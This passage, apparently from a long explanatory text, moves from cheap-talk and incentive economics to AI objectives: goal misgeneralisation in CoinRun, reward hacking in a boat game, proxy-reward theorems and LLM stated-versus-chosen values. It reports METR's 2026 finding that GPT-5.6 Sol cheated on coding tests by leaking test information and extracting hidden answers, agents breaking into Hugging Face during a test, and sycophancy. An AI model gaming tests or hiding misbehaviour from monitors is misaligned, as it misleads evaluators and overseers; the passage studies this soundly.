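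Suppose the university has two messages, "teaching counts a little" and "teaching counts a lot", and uses the second when *t* is above some cutoff *c*. A lecturer who hears "a little" teaches for a share *c*/2 of her time, the average of the values below *c*. If she hears "a lot", she teaches for (1 + *c*)/2. When *t* is exactly *c*, the university must be indifferent between the messages, so its ideal, *c* + *g*, has to lie halfway between her two responses:

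*c* + *g* = (2*c* + 1)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*g*

If *g* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. Universities that give teaching weights of 0.35 and 1 then make the same claim, and the lecturer spends 65% of her time on teaching in either case. If *g* is 1/4 or more, there is no cutoff above zero, and the lecturer learns nothing from the university's statement. Three different messages are possible only if *g* is below 1/12.

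Crawford and Sobel also show, under further assumptions, that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if they settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may settle on a less informative one, because there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the proof that the interval equilibria exist, but supplied a correct one.

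Speakers are often penalised for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, studies speakers who face a penalty for misrepresenting what they know. They still exaggerate, but listeners can allow for much of the exaggeration. Speakers with the highest values still all make the same claim, however large the penalty. A university that feared complaints from disappointed lecturers would therefore reveal more than one that didn't, though its claims would probably still be slightly too favourable.

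People also misstate their preferences without meaning to mislead anyone. Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 29 experimental studies, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average when no real money was involved. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues found a smaller bias using only studies that had asked about hypothetical and real payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to about 2.6.

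Suppose the department asks its graduates what they would give to a teaching fund. Dividing their answers by 1.35 might be about right, but the ratios vary so much that it could be badly wrong. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they were asked in other ways, so the department might do better to offer a few fixed amounts. Some of the bias may still be strategic. A graduate who wants the fund to exist has a reason to name a generous figure if his answer affects only whether the university sets it up, not what he pays.

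### A pledge by chief executives

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a US association of such executives, promising to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for signs of this commitment in more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had joined the statement.

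They found very few. Many of the companies revised their governance guidelines in the next two years, but the revisions generally did not improve the other groups' position, and most companies kept a commitment to put shareholders first. When shareholders of 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the pledge, all 26 companies opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing did not require any changes. The companies also kept paying directors in ways that tied their interests closely to shareholder value, and none linked directors' pay to the treatment of other groups. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the pledge was mostly for show.

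The evidence on chief executives' pay is more mixed. In a companion article, *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, the same two scholars found that slightly more than half of 97 of the largest US companies included some environmental, social or governance measure in the chief executive's pay for 2020. But most of these measures covered only a narrow part of what matters to employees, customers or communities. They warn, on multitask grounds, that such bonuses might leave those groups worse off overall by drawing attention away from what the companies don't measure.

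Most of the evidence on the pledge itself consists of other statements made to a different audience. Executives addressed the pledge to the public and their objections to shareholders and the securities regulator, whom it is riskier to mislead. Even so, saying that nothing needs to change is ambiguous. The Business Roundtable said the best chief executives had long run their companies in line with the pledge, and if so, an honest signatory might also have had nothing to change.

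Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, found that in 2019 the signatories already scored higher than other companies on treatment of employees and communities, human rights, resource use and emissions. Signing also predicted high scores in most of these areas in later years, and further improvement in the scores for employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

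Dammann and Lawrence explain this with a signalling argument. Executives who sign the pledge and then act against it risk public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Those who never shared its values are more likely to do this, so signing is riskier for them on average, and they should be less likely to sign.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Bebchuk and Tallarita ask whether signing changed the companies, while Dammann and Lawrence ask whether signatories differ from other companies. Signatories could be better employers even if signing the pledge didn't improve any of them. I would put limited weight on the scores, though, because such ratings depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Neither study shows that executives would sacrifice profit for their employees, and Dammann and Lawrence read the pledge as compatible with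 running a company ultimately for its shareholders.

### When a penalty increases lateness

So far, a reward or penalty has simply been added to what the agent already wanted. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case where that assumption fails. In 1998 they recorded how many parents came late to collect their children from ten private nurseries in Haifa. After four weeks, six nurseries, which the researchers had selected at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine ended after week 16. The average number of late pick-ups per nursery each week was as follows:

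| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six nurseries | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six nurseries with the fine** | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| **Four nurseries without it** | 10 | 9 | 8 |

An analyst who treated the 10-shekel fine as a reduction in the payoff of coming late would have predicted less lateness, but lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation in which the parents are selfish and want the same thing throughout. At first, parents don't know whether the owner is severe enough to expel a child, so they are careful not to provoke her. When she introduces a small fine, they conclude that this is the worst she will do. They still believe this after she cancels the fine. On this account, the analyst was right about the parents' payoffs but missed a change in their beliefs.

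Their other explanation is that the parents' motive changed. Parents had seen the teacher who waited with their child as generous, and didn't want to take advantage of her. The fine turned her waiting into a service they could buy as often as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that people keep treating something as a commodity after its price is removed. They say their data can't refute either explanation. But in another of their experiments, people who got a tiny payment for each correct answer in an IQ test did worse than people who were offered no payment per answer. That result fits a change of motive better than it fits the idea that parents learned something about the nursery owners.

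The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the nursery data, complaining in a passage quoted by Econlib that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten nurseries whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose when the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before. The second study answers part of the criticism, but it is a short, unpublished note by the same two researchers.

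A penalty worked in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging for late pick-ups in 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) compares late pick-ups at 32 municipal centres before and after the change, and finds that the monthly average fell from about 159 to 96. The town had first consulted parents and stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. It also charged more for longer delays and for families with higher incomes, and could exclude a child as a last resort. Both of the Haifa explanations are consistent with this. Parents couldn't treat the charge as the worst that might happen, because their child could be excluded, and the appeal on behalf of the staff may have kept them from thinking they were simply paying for extra time. Since the town did all of these things at once, we can't tell which mattered.

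A laboratory experiment by Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, separates the motives better. Subjects were paid in advance for a task, and anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine in proportion to the extra work, but fines had opposite effects on different people. Subjects whom a separate measure classed as concerned for others performed worse when there was a fine, and the more selfish ones performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, it no longer looked like compensation, and the first group did the task more often.

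*Fee vs Fine* reports a similar split in an experiment where subjects could take money. Faced with a penalty, some took more and others stopped taking any. A fee paid beforehand significantly reduced the total taken, but a fine of the same amount afterwards did not. An analyst who knows only the size of a penalty may therefore misjudge its effect, particularly if the penalty is small and people were already holding back for other reasons.

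### Predicting from words and from incentives

The lecturer who enjoys teaching might have a colleague who enjoys it less, so that his first hour is worth 2 to him instead of 6. With a bonus of 2, she teaches for 20 hours and he doesn't teach at all. The incentive scheme can't explain the difference because it is the same for both. Asking them might explain it, especially if the person asking has no say in their promotion. Statements can likewise be useful for comparing companies under similar pressure from shareholders, as Dammann and Lawrence found, even if they are a poor guide to how much any of the companies will change.

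The incentive scheme is the better guide to what happens if the bonus rises from 2 to 4. In the model, the lecturer cuts her teaching from 20 hours to 10. She might sincerely deny beforehand that she would, just as people sincerely overstate what they would pay. The Kenyan teachers probably wouldn't have described their goal as running more exam-preparation sessions, but an analyst who knew the formula would have expected them to do it. Predicting behaviour from incentives is safest when the reward is large, the agent understands it, and it doesn't change how the agent sees the job or the relationship. The Haifa fine was small and probably changed how parents saw their relationship with the day-care centres.

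For the lectureship, the promise on the website is weak evidence, because the department gains if applicants believe it and loses little if the panel ignores it. The panel's private remarks are better evidence if its members can choose freely. If the department will lose a post unless it publishes more, the funding formula is probably the better guide, and the most published finalist should be the favourite. That would change if the panel had announced that teaching would count for half the marks and that every candidate would see the scores. Its members could still choose someone else, but the best teacher would be able to check their decision against the scores.

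## Intended, written and learned objectives in artificial agents

A lecturer has her own tastes before the university's incentives act on them, whereas an artificial agent gets whatever goals it has from training. Its designers don't choose those goals directly, so they need to distinguish three objectives. The intended objective is what they want the agent to achieve, the written objective is the reward function, and the learned objective is what the trained policy pursues, so far as it pursues anything. An analyst needs the learned objective to predict the agent's choices, but it is the hardest of the three to find out because nobody writes it down.

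### A coin at the right-hand end

Imagine an agent that starts each level in the middle of a corridor and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin always lies at the right-hand end. The designer wants the agent to get the coin, and the reward function matches that intention exactly. Two simple policies would earn the following rewards:

| | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin at the left-hand end |
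|---|---|---|
| **"Get the coin"** | 10 | 10 |
| **"Go right"** | 10 | 0 |

"Go right" and "get the coin" both earn 10 on every training level, so the reward doesn't favour either policy. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network to learn, and "go right" doesn't require it to recognise a coin. If 2% of the training levels had the coin on the left, "go right" would average only 9.8, and the reward would favour "get the coin".

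Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. They used 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested the agent with coins in random places. It still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

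An agent that ignores coins can still pick up many of them, because they often lie in its path. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Judged only by its success rate, the trained agent would have seemed to have half learned the intended goal.

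The agent's behaviour fitted "go right", but it also fitted "go to the wall", since the coin had always been at the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right" but not "go to the wall". However, the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so the agent's actions and its reward estimates fitted different goals. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internals of an agent of this kind and found signs that it didn't represent the coin at all.

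Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something else. They make "appears to pursue" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They count the agent as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the path more probable. In a small grid world, this test classified a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position as goal-directed. It assigned only a 7% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that got lost when its starting point changed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

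More varied training can prevent the error, but the designer has to know what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and finds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learns to find coins anywhere. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward function did not cover that choice, and the designer may not have intended either outcome.

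### When the reward leaves something out

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong objective even though the written one was right. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a case where the written objective was wrong. They trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

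Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues point out that an analyst who sees an agent misbehave can tell the two failures apart by checking how it scores on the written reward it was trained on. The boat scored well on its reward, while the CoinRun agent scored badly.

A reward function can also cause trouble by rewarding only some of the things its designers value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four, and because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier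 to measure.

Suppose revenue and quality both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. As the system raises revenue and quality equally, at the expense of diversity and well-being, the totals change as follows.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Rewarded total | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
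| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

A weak system that got only as far as the second line would have produced the best possible result. A stronger one continues because the rewarded total is still rising. The last step raises that total by 1% but lowers the true utility by almost 12%. The same reward function can therefore go from useful to harmful as a system gets better at optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. They describe each state of the world by *L* attributes, each with a minimum value. The human's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and rises with every attribute. The robot gets a fixed proxy, a continuous function of only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, that rises with each of them. The robot then raises the proxy as far as possible.

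If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The floor may be harmless. But suppose that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Then for any *u*, however low, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the human with a utility of *u* or less if that attribute's floor is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that this compactness condition is both sufficient and necessary for the result.

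Roughly speaking, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this. If the human valued only the sum of two attributes, and one could always be traded for the other unit for unit, the robot could raise one and lower the other for ever without harming her. The acceptable states would form an endless strip, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The recommendation system's losses are limited for a different reason, namely that diversity and well-being can't usefully fall below zero. Losses can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can get much worse.

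The theorem also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones, as teaching competed with research for the lecturer's hours. It further assumes that the robot never stops and never gets a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine cases where some of these assumptions don't hold. If the robot must keep the omitted attributes constant, anything it gains on a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, diversity and well-being at 7 already use 98 of the 100 units, so the system couldn't improve anything. It is also hard to make a robot leave unlisted attributes unchanged.

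Their other remedy is to update the proxy regularly, so that it rewards the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, the proxy would reward revenue and quality until all four attributes reached 5, and the human should then stop the system. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. She must also remain able to correct the robot, which was the problem in the off-switch game.

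*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any amount of misspecification, however small, permits a catastrophic proxy. The theorem concerns the worst proxy consistent with a given degree of error, not every proxy. According to the paper, the one constructed in the proof isn't particularly natural, and most natural proxies should do well if the permitted error is small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result covers every proxy that omits something, but only under their conditions on trade-offs and floors.

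A designer can also go wrong by putting too much into a reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A designer who wants an agent to open chests might add a reward for collecting keys, and the agent might then collect keys it has no use for. An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end when the designer rewards only the end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

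### Whether reward becomes the goal

Many people assume that an agent trained to earn reward will want reward. Alex Turner disputed this in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a basic policy-gradient method, the training program lets the agent act and then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η*R*∇log π(*a* | *s*)

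Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. A positive reward therefore makes the agent more likely to act the same way again, and a larger reward has a stronger effect. The reward appears only as a multiplier in the training program, and the formula does not require the network to represent reward, let alone choose actions to get it.

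Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. Earning a lot of reward in training isn't enough, because an agent that cares only about the task may earn just as much. He later specified that his argument concerns methods that adjust the policy directly, without learning to predict what the agent's actions will lead to. PPO, which Langosco and colleagues used, is one of these methods.

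The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some agents, for example, learn to predict the reward that each sequence of actions would bring and then search for the best sequence, so they do choose actions for the sake of predicted reward. Part of the disagreement may be verbal. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that guides learning from the outcome the agent tries to bring about. Once training ends, only the second still affects what the agent does.

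CoinRun supports Turner's claim that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that seeks it. The agent ran past a coin worth 10 because going right had earned reward before. But this result doesn't show whether a language model would seek reward, because the CoinRun agent was a small network that saw only the pixels of a game and had little opportunity to form any idea of reward. A language model has read about how developers train and score such models, so it could in principle work out what a scorer is looking for and aim for that.

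*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to predict behaviour without settling that question. An AI system might seek reward, care about its tasks, or have some unrelated long-term goal that it serves by doing well in training. An analyst can expect highly rewarded behaviour in all three cases. The post, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "motivation" only as a model of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, without claiming to describe any mechanism inside it.

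According to *Physics of RL*, training strengthens patterns of reasoning that go with high reward. Suppose that in the corridor, the odds that the agent follows "get the coin" rather than "go right" start at 1 to 99, because "go right" is easier to learn. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies these odds by *e* to the power 0.1*d*, where *d* is the average reward for "get the coin" minus the average reward for "go right". If the coin is always on the right, *d* is zero and the odds stay at 1 to 99. If it is on the left in 2% of levels, *d* is 0.2, and after 500 rounds the odds are about 222 to 1 in favour of "get the coin".

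Reward is therefore a good guide to behaviour where training has rewarded one pattern more than another. When two patterns have earned the same reward, we can't use it to predict which the agent will follow once they diverge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise says that systems with different motives may behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them.

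There is still some reason to think that reward-seeking is more likely than other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from January 2026, calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and a system that has it needs no indirect reasoning to do well in training. A system with an unrelated long-term goal has to work out that doing well in training will help it later. But the post adds that several similar goals share these advantages. For example, a model might want to pass whatever test it is given, even if passing earns no reward.

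### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

Language models now provide evidence that was not available from CoinRun. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls its new flagship model. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

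METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how it scores these attempts:

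| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. Measuring an agent's ability is difficult partly because it requires an assumption about what the agent is trying to achieve. If Sol was trying to solve each task within the rules, counting its cheating as failure makes sense. If it was trying to get a passing score, it may have cheated on tasks that it could have solved properly, and the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the same attempts as successes overstates its ability when the cheat was much easier than the task. METR also considered other evidence, including benchmark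 results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI's own system card also mentions instances of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and OpenAI had little reason to want the cheating exaggerated.

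An analyst who predicted Sol's behaviour from its designers' intentions would have expected it to follow the rules. Its cheating is less surprising given how developers score such work, because a program that checks whether code passes its tests may reward a cheat as much as a solution. This favours predicting from reward over predicting from intentions, but it doesn't show that Sol is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Passing METR's tests presumably earned Sol no reward, since METR was measuring the model, not training it. Sol may have the goal of passing tests, or it may have a collection of habits that were rewarded in training. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat, which fits context-dependent habits a little better than a single fixed goal.

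METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. To find where such motives come from, researchers would need to connect them to what particular training runs rewarded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to look for such connections.

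Future models may be harder to interpret even if they cheat less. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Training against every cheat that a monitor catches would reward "don't cheat" and "don't get caught" equally. The two would differ only when the monitor misses a cheat, just as "get the coin" and "go right" differed only when the coin moved.

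### Faithful agents that do badly together

Even if the three objectives match perfectly, agents that act for different people can produce bad results. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each person delegates a decision to a machine. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beach road. Suppose each passenger has the same payoffs as the car.

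| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is the dominant strategy for both cars, so each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4. Each car is doing what its passenger would want, given what the other car does, so correcting either car's objective wouldn't help.

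The loss can be much larger. Suppose we change the dollar table so that mutual cooperation pays $100 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, a lone defector gets $101 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Two perfectly faithful agents of selfish people will defect, because defecting brings $1 more whatever the other does, and their principals will each get $1 instead of $100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that faithful, fully capable agents can lose almost the whole range of possible welfare, even in a game with a single equilibrium.

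Making the agents' interests more similar doesn't always prevent this. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both get that number. Otherwise, both get the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so their interests are nearly the same. But each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the agents' preferences can become as similar as we like while the loss still approaches its maximum.

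Agents that can cooperate avoid such losses but may still not maximise their principals' total welfare. Multiplying one car's payoffs by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, so it serves its passenger as faithfully as before. But if the two cars cooperate by maximising the sum of their payoffs, that passenger will get the autobahn every time, even if the other passenger is in more of a hurry. Sourbut and colleagues guarantee only that the result will be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no passenger could do better without another doing worse. To maximise total welfare, the agents must also have payoff scales that match those of their principals. That requires comparing one person's payoffs with another's, which standard game theory doesn't do.

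### Right objectives and wrong beliefs

The other limit applies even to a single agent. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why rewarding honesty and penalising deception needn't lead a language model to a safe Nash equilibrium. The model may act on a mistaken picture of the world, its behaviour may never settle down, and classical theory can't easily explain why it would persist in behaviour that brings less reward than a safe alternative. They propose replacing Nash equilibrium with Berk–Nash rationalisability, an idea from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. The agent chooses what is best according to the picture of the world that best fits the results of its own behaviour, though every picture it can form may be wrong.

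Suppose an assistant gets a reward when a user approves of its answer. When a user is mistaken, the assistant can agree or politely correct the mistake. It can represent users only as touchy or easily pleased, but real users are neither.

| | Approval after agreeing | Approval after correcting |
|---|---|---|
| **Real users** | 60% | 70% |
| **Touchy users** | 60% | 50% |
| **Easily pleased users** | 90% | 95% |

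An assistant that always agrees gets 60% approval, exactly what it expects from touchy users, so it keeps agreeing. If it tried correcting people for a while, it would get 70% approval. That is closer to the 50% it expects from touchy users than to the 95% it expects from easily pleased ones, so it would conclude that users are touchy and go back to agreeing. (Xu and colleagues measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the same result here.) The assistant's objective is approval, and it maximises approval as well as its beliefs allow, but it settles on agreeing, which gets less approval than correcting. Doubling the reward for approval wouldn't help, because it would double the value of both options. The robot whose list of possible objectives left out the true one was stuck for a similar reason.

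Xu and colleagues argue that developers should therefore work on what a model can believe as well as on what they reward. They tested six families of language models, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and report that safe behaviour appeared only in narrow ranges of reward, as their theory predicts. They go too far in calling flattery and deception "structural necessities" rather than errors. Their theory shows that a mistaken picture of the world could produce such behaviour, but not that the tested models have one. A model might also flatter people because its training rewarded flattery, in which case changing the reward should help.

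An analyst who uses the theory must still specify the agent's utility function, its possible actions, their real consequences and the pictures of the world it can form. In the example, we could tell the assistant was mistaken only because we had assumed it wanted approval. If it had wanted to avoid arguments, agreeing might have been the right choice.

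## What language models say they prefer and what they choose

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can answer questions about what it prefers. If its answers matched its choices, an analyst could learn its objective by asking.

To find out what a model says it prefers, researchers usually ask it an abstract question, such as whether privacy should take priority over truthfulness. To find out what it chooses, most describe a concrete case and ask the model to pick an option, while a few make the model carry out the task it picks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether a model is conscious or feels anything.

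### One life for five

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it answered yes. They then described a driverless car that was about to hit five pedestrians. The model chose to swerve if the car would hit one other person, but not if it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to swerve as a deviation from the model's stated principle.

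But a single preference could produce all three answers. Suppose the model weights harm that the car causes by swerving *w* times as heavily as harm it fails to prevent. Swerving into one person to save five is better if *w* is below 5, but swerving into two is better only if *w* is below 2.5. A model with a *w* of 3 would answer as GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 had agreed to sacrifice one life for five, and Gu and colleagues took that as agreement to sacrifice two.

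In another item, GPT-4.1 said that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. Playing Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women over the better-paid one. Playing Kate, it chose the better-paid of two men, although the salaries and descriptions matched those in Peter's case. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention gender. An analyst who believed that explanation would expect Peter to choose the same way. However, the opening question was about people in general, and the model may have been guessing what Kate would want.

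Gu and colleagues wrote 23 abstract questions on topics including moral dilemmas, risk, fairness and reciprocity, each in ten wordings. They compared how often a model backed a principle in the abstract with how often it chose accordingly in concrete cases. If a model backed the principle in all ten wordings but followed it in six cases out of ten, the deviation between the two would be 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Deviations on single questions ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 is a complete reversal.

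These averages depend partly on which cases the researchers wrote, since they varied the cases to find where a choice flips. They also report Kullback–Leibler divergences, which average 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, and conclude that context affects GPT-4.1's principles more deeply. The divergences look less reliable, because the researchers list a deviation of 0.312 and a divergence of zero for one Gemini question, and the divergence can be zero only if there is no deviation.

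They also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the abstract questions, although it did choose in the concrete cases.

### Endorsing a value and acting on it

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In one task, the model rated how strongly it agreed with a value in a given setting. In the other, it chose between two written actions, one meant to express the value and one meant to reject it. Shen and colleagues used eight wordings for each task and averaged the answers.

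For example, a model asked about work in India disagreed with social power as a value but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. A manager might do all of that just to finish a project on time. People from the countries concerned checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% correct, so some of the apparent gap may come from actions that were badly matched to the values.

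Shen and colleagues measure agreement between the two tasks with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 0.179, and GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564. The statements and chosen actions conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases, but the F1 scores look worse because they ignore every case where a model endorses a value and acts on it. Suppose that in 100 cases a model accepts the value in both tasks 80 times, rejects it in both 5 times and is inconsistent 15 times. Its answers agree in 85% of cases, but its F1 score is 2 × 5/(2 × 5 + 15) = 0.4.

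Even with 85% agreement, the statements may not be useful for predicting actions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent in 1,421 of 7,392 cases, and in 1,385 of those it rejected the value in its statement and then chose the action that expressed it. Its F1 score implies that it chose the opposing action only about 190 times. Always predicting that it would act on the value would therefore be wrong about 3% of the time, while predicting from its statements would be wrong 19% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the two methods are about equally accurate.

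### Letting a model answer "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when researchers accept neutral answers like Claude's instead of forcing a choice. They studied 24 models and 16 values. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should generally take priority. To measure choices, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system had to decide between two actions, and credited a win to each value that supported the chosen action.

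Each model thus had two rankings of the same 16 values. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one reverses the other. The results depended heavily on where the model could answer "equal" or "it depends":

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between statements and choices |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
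| In the abstract questions only | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
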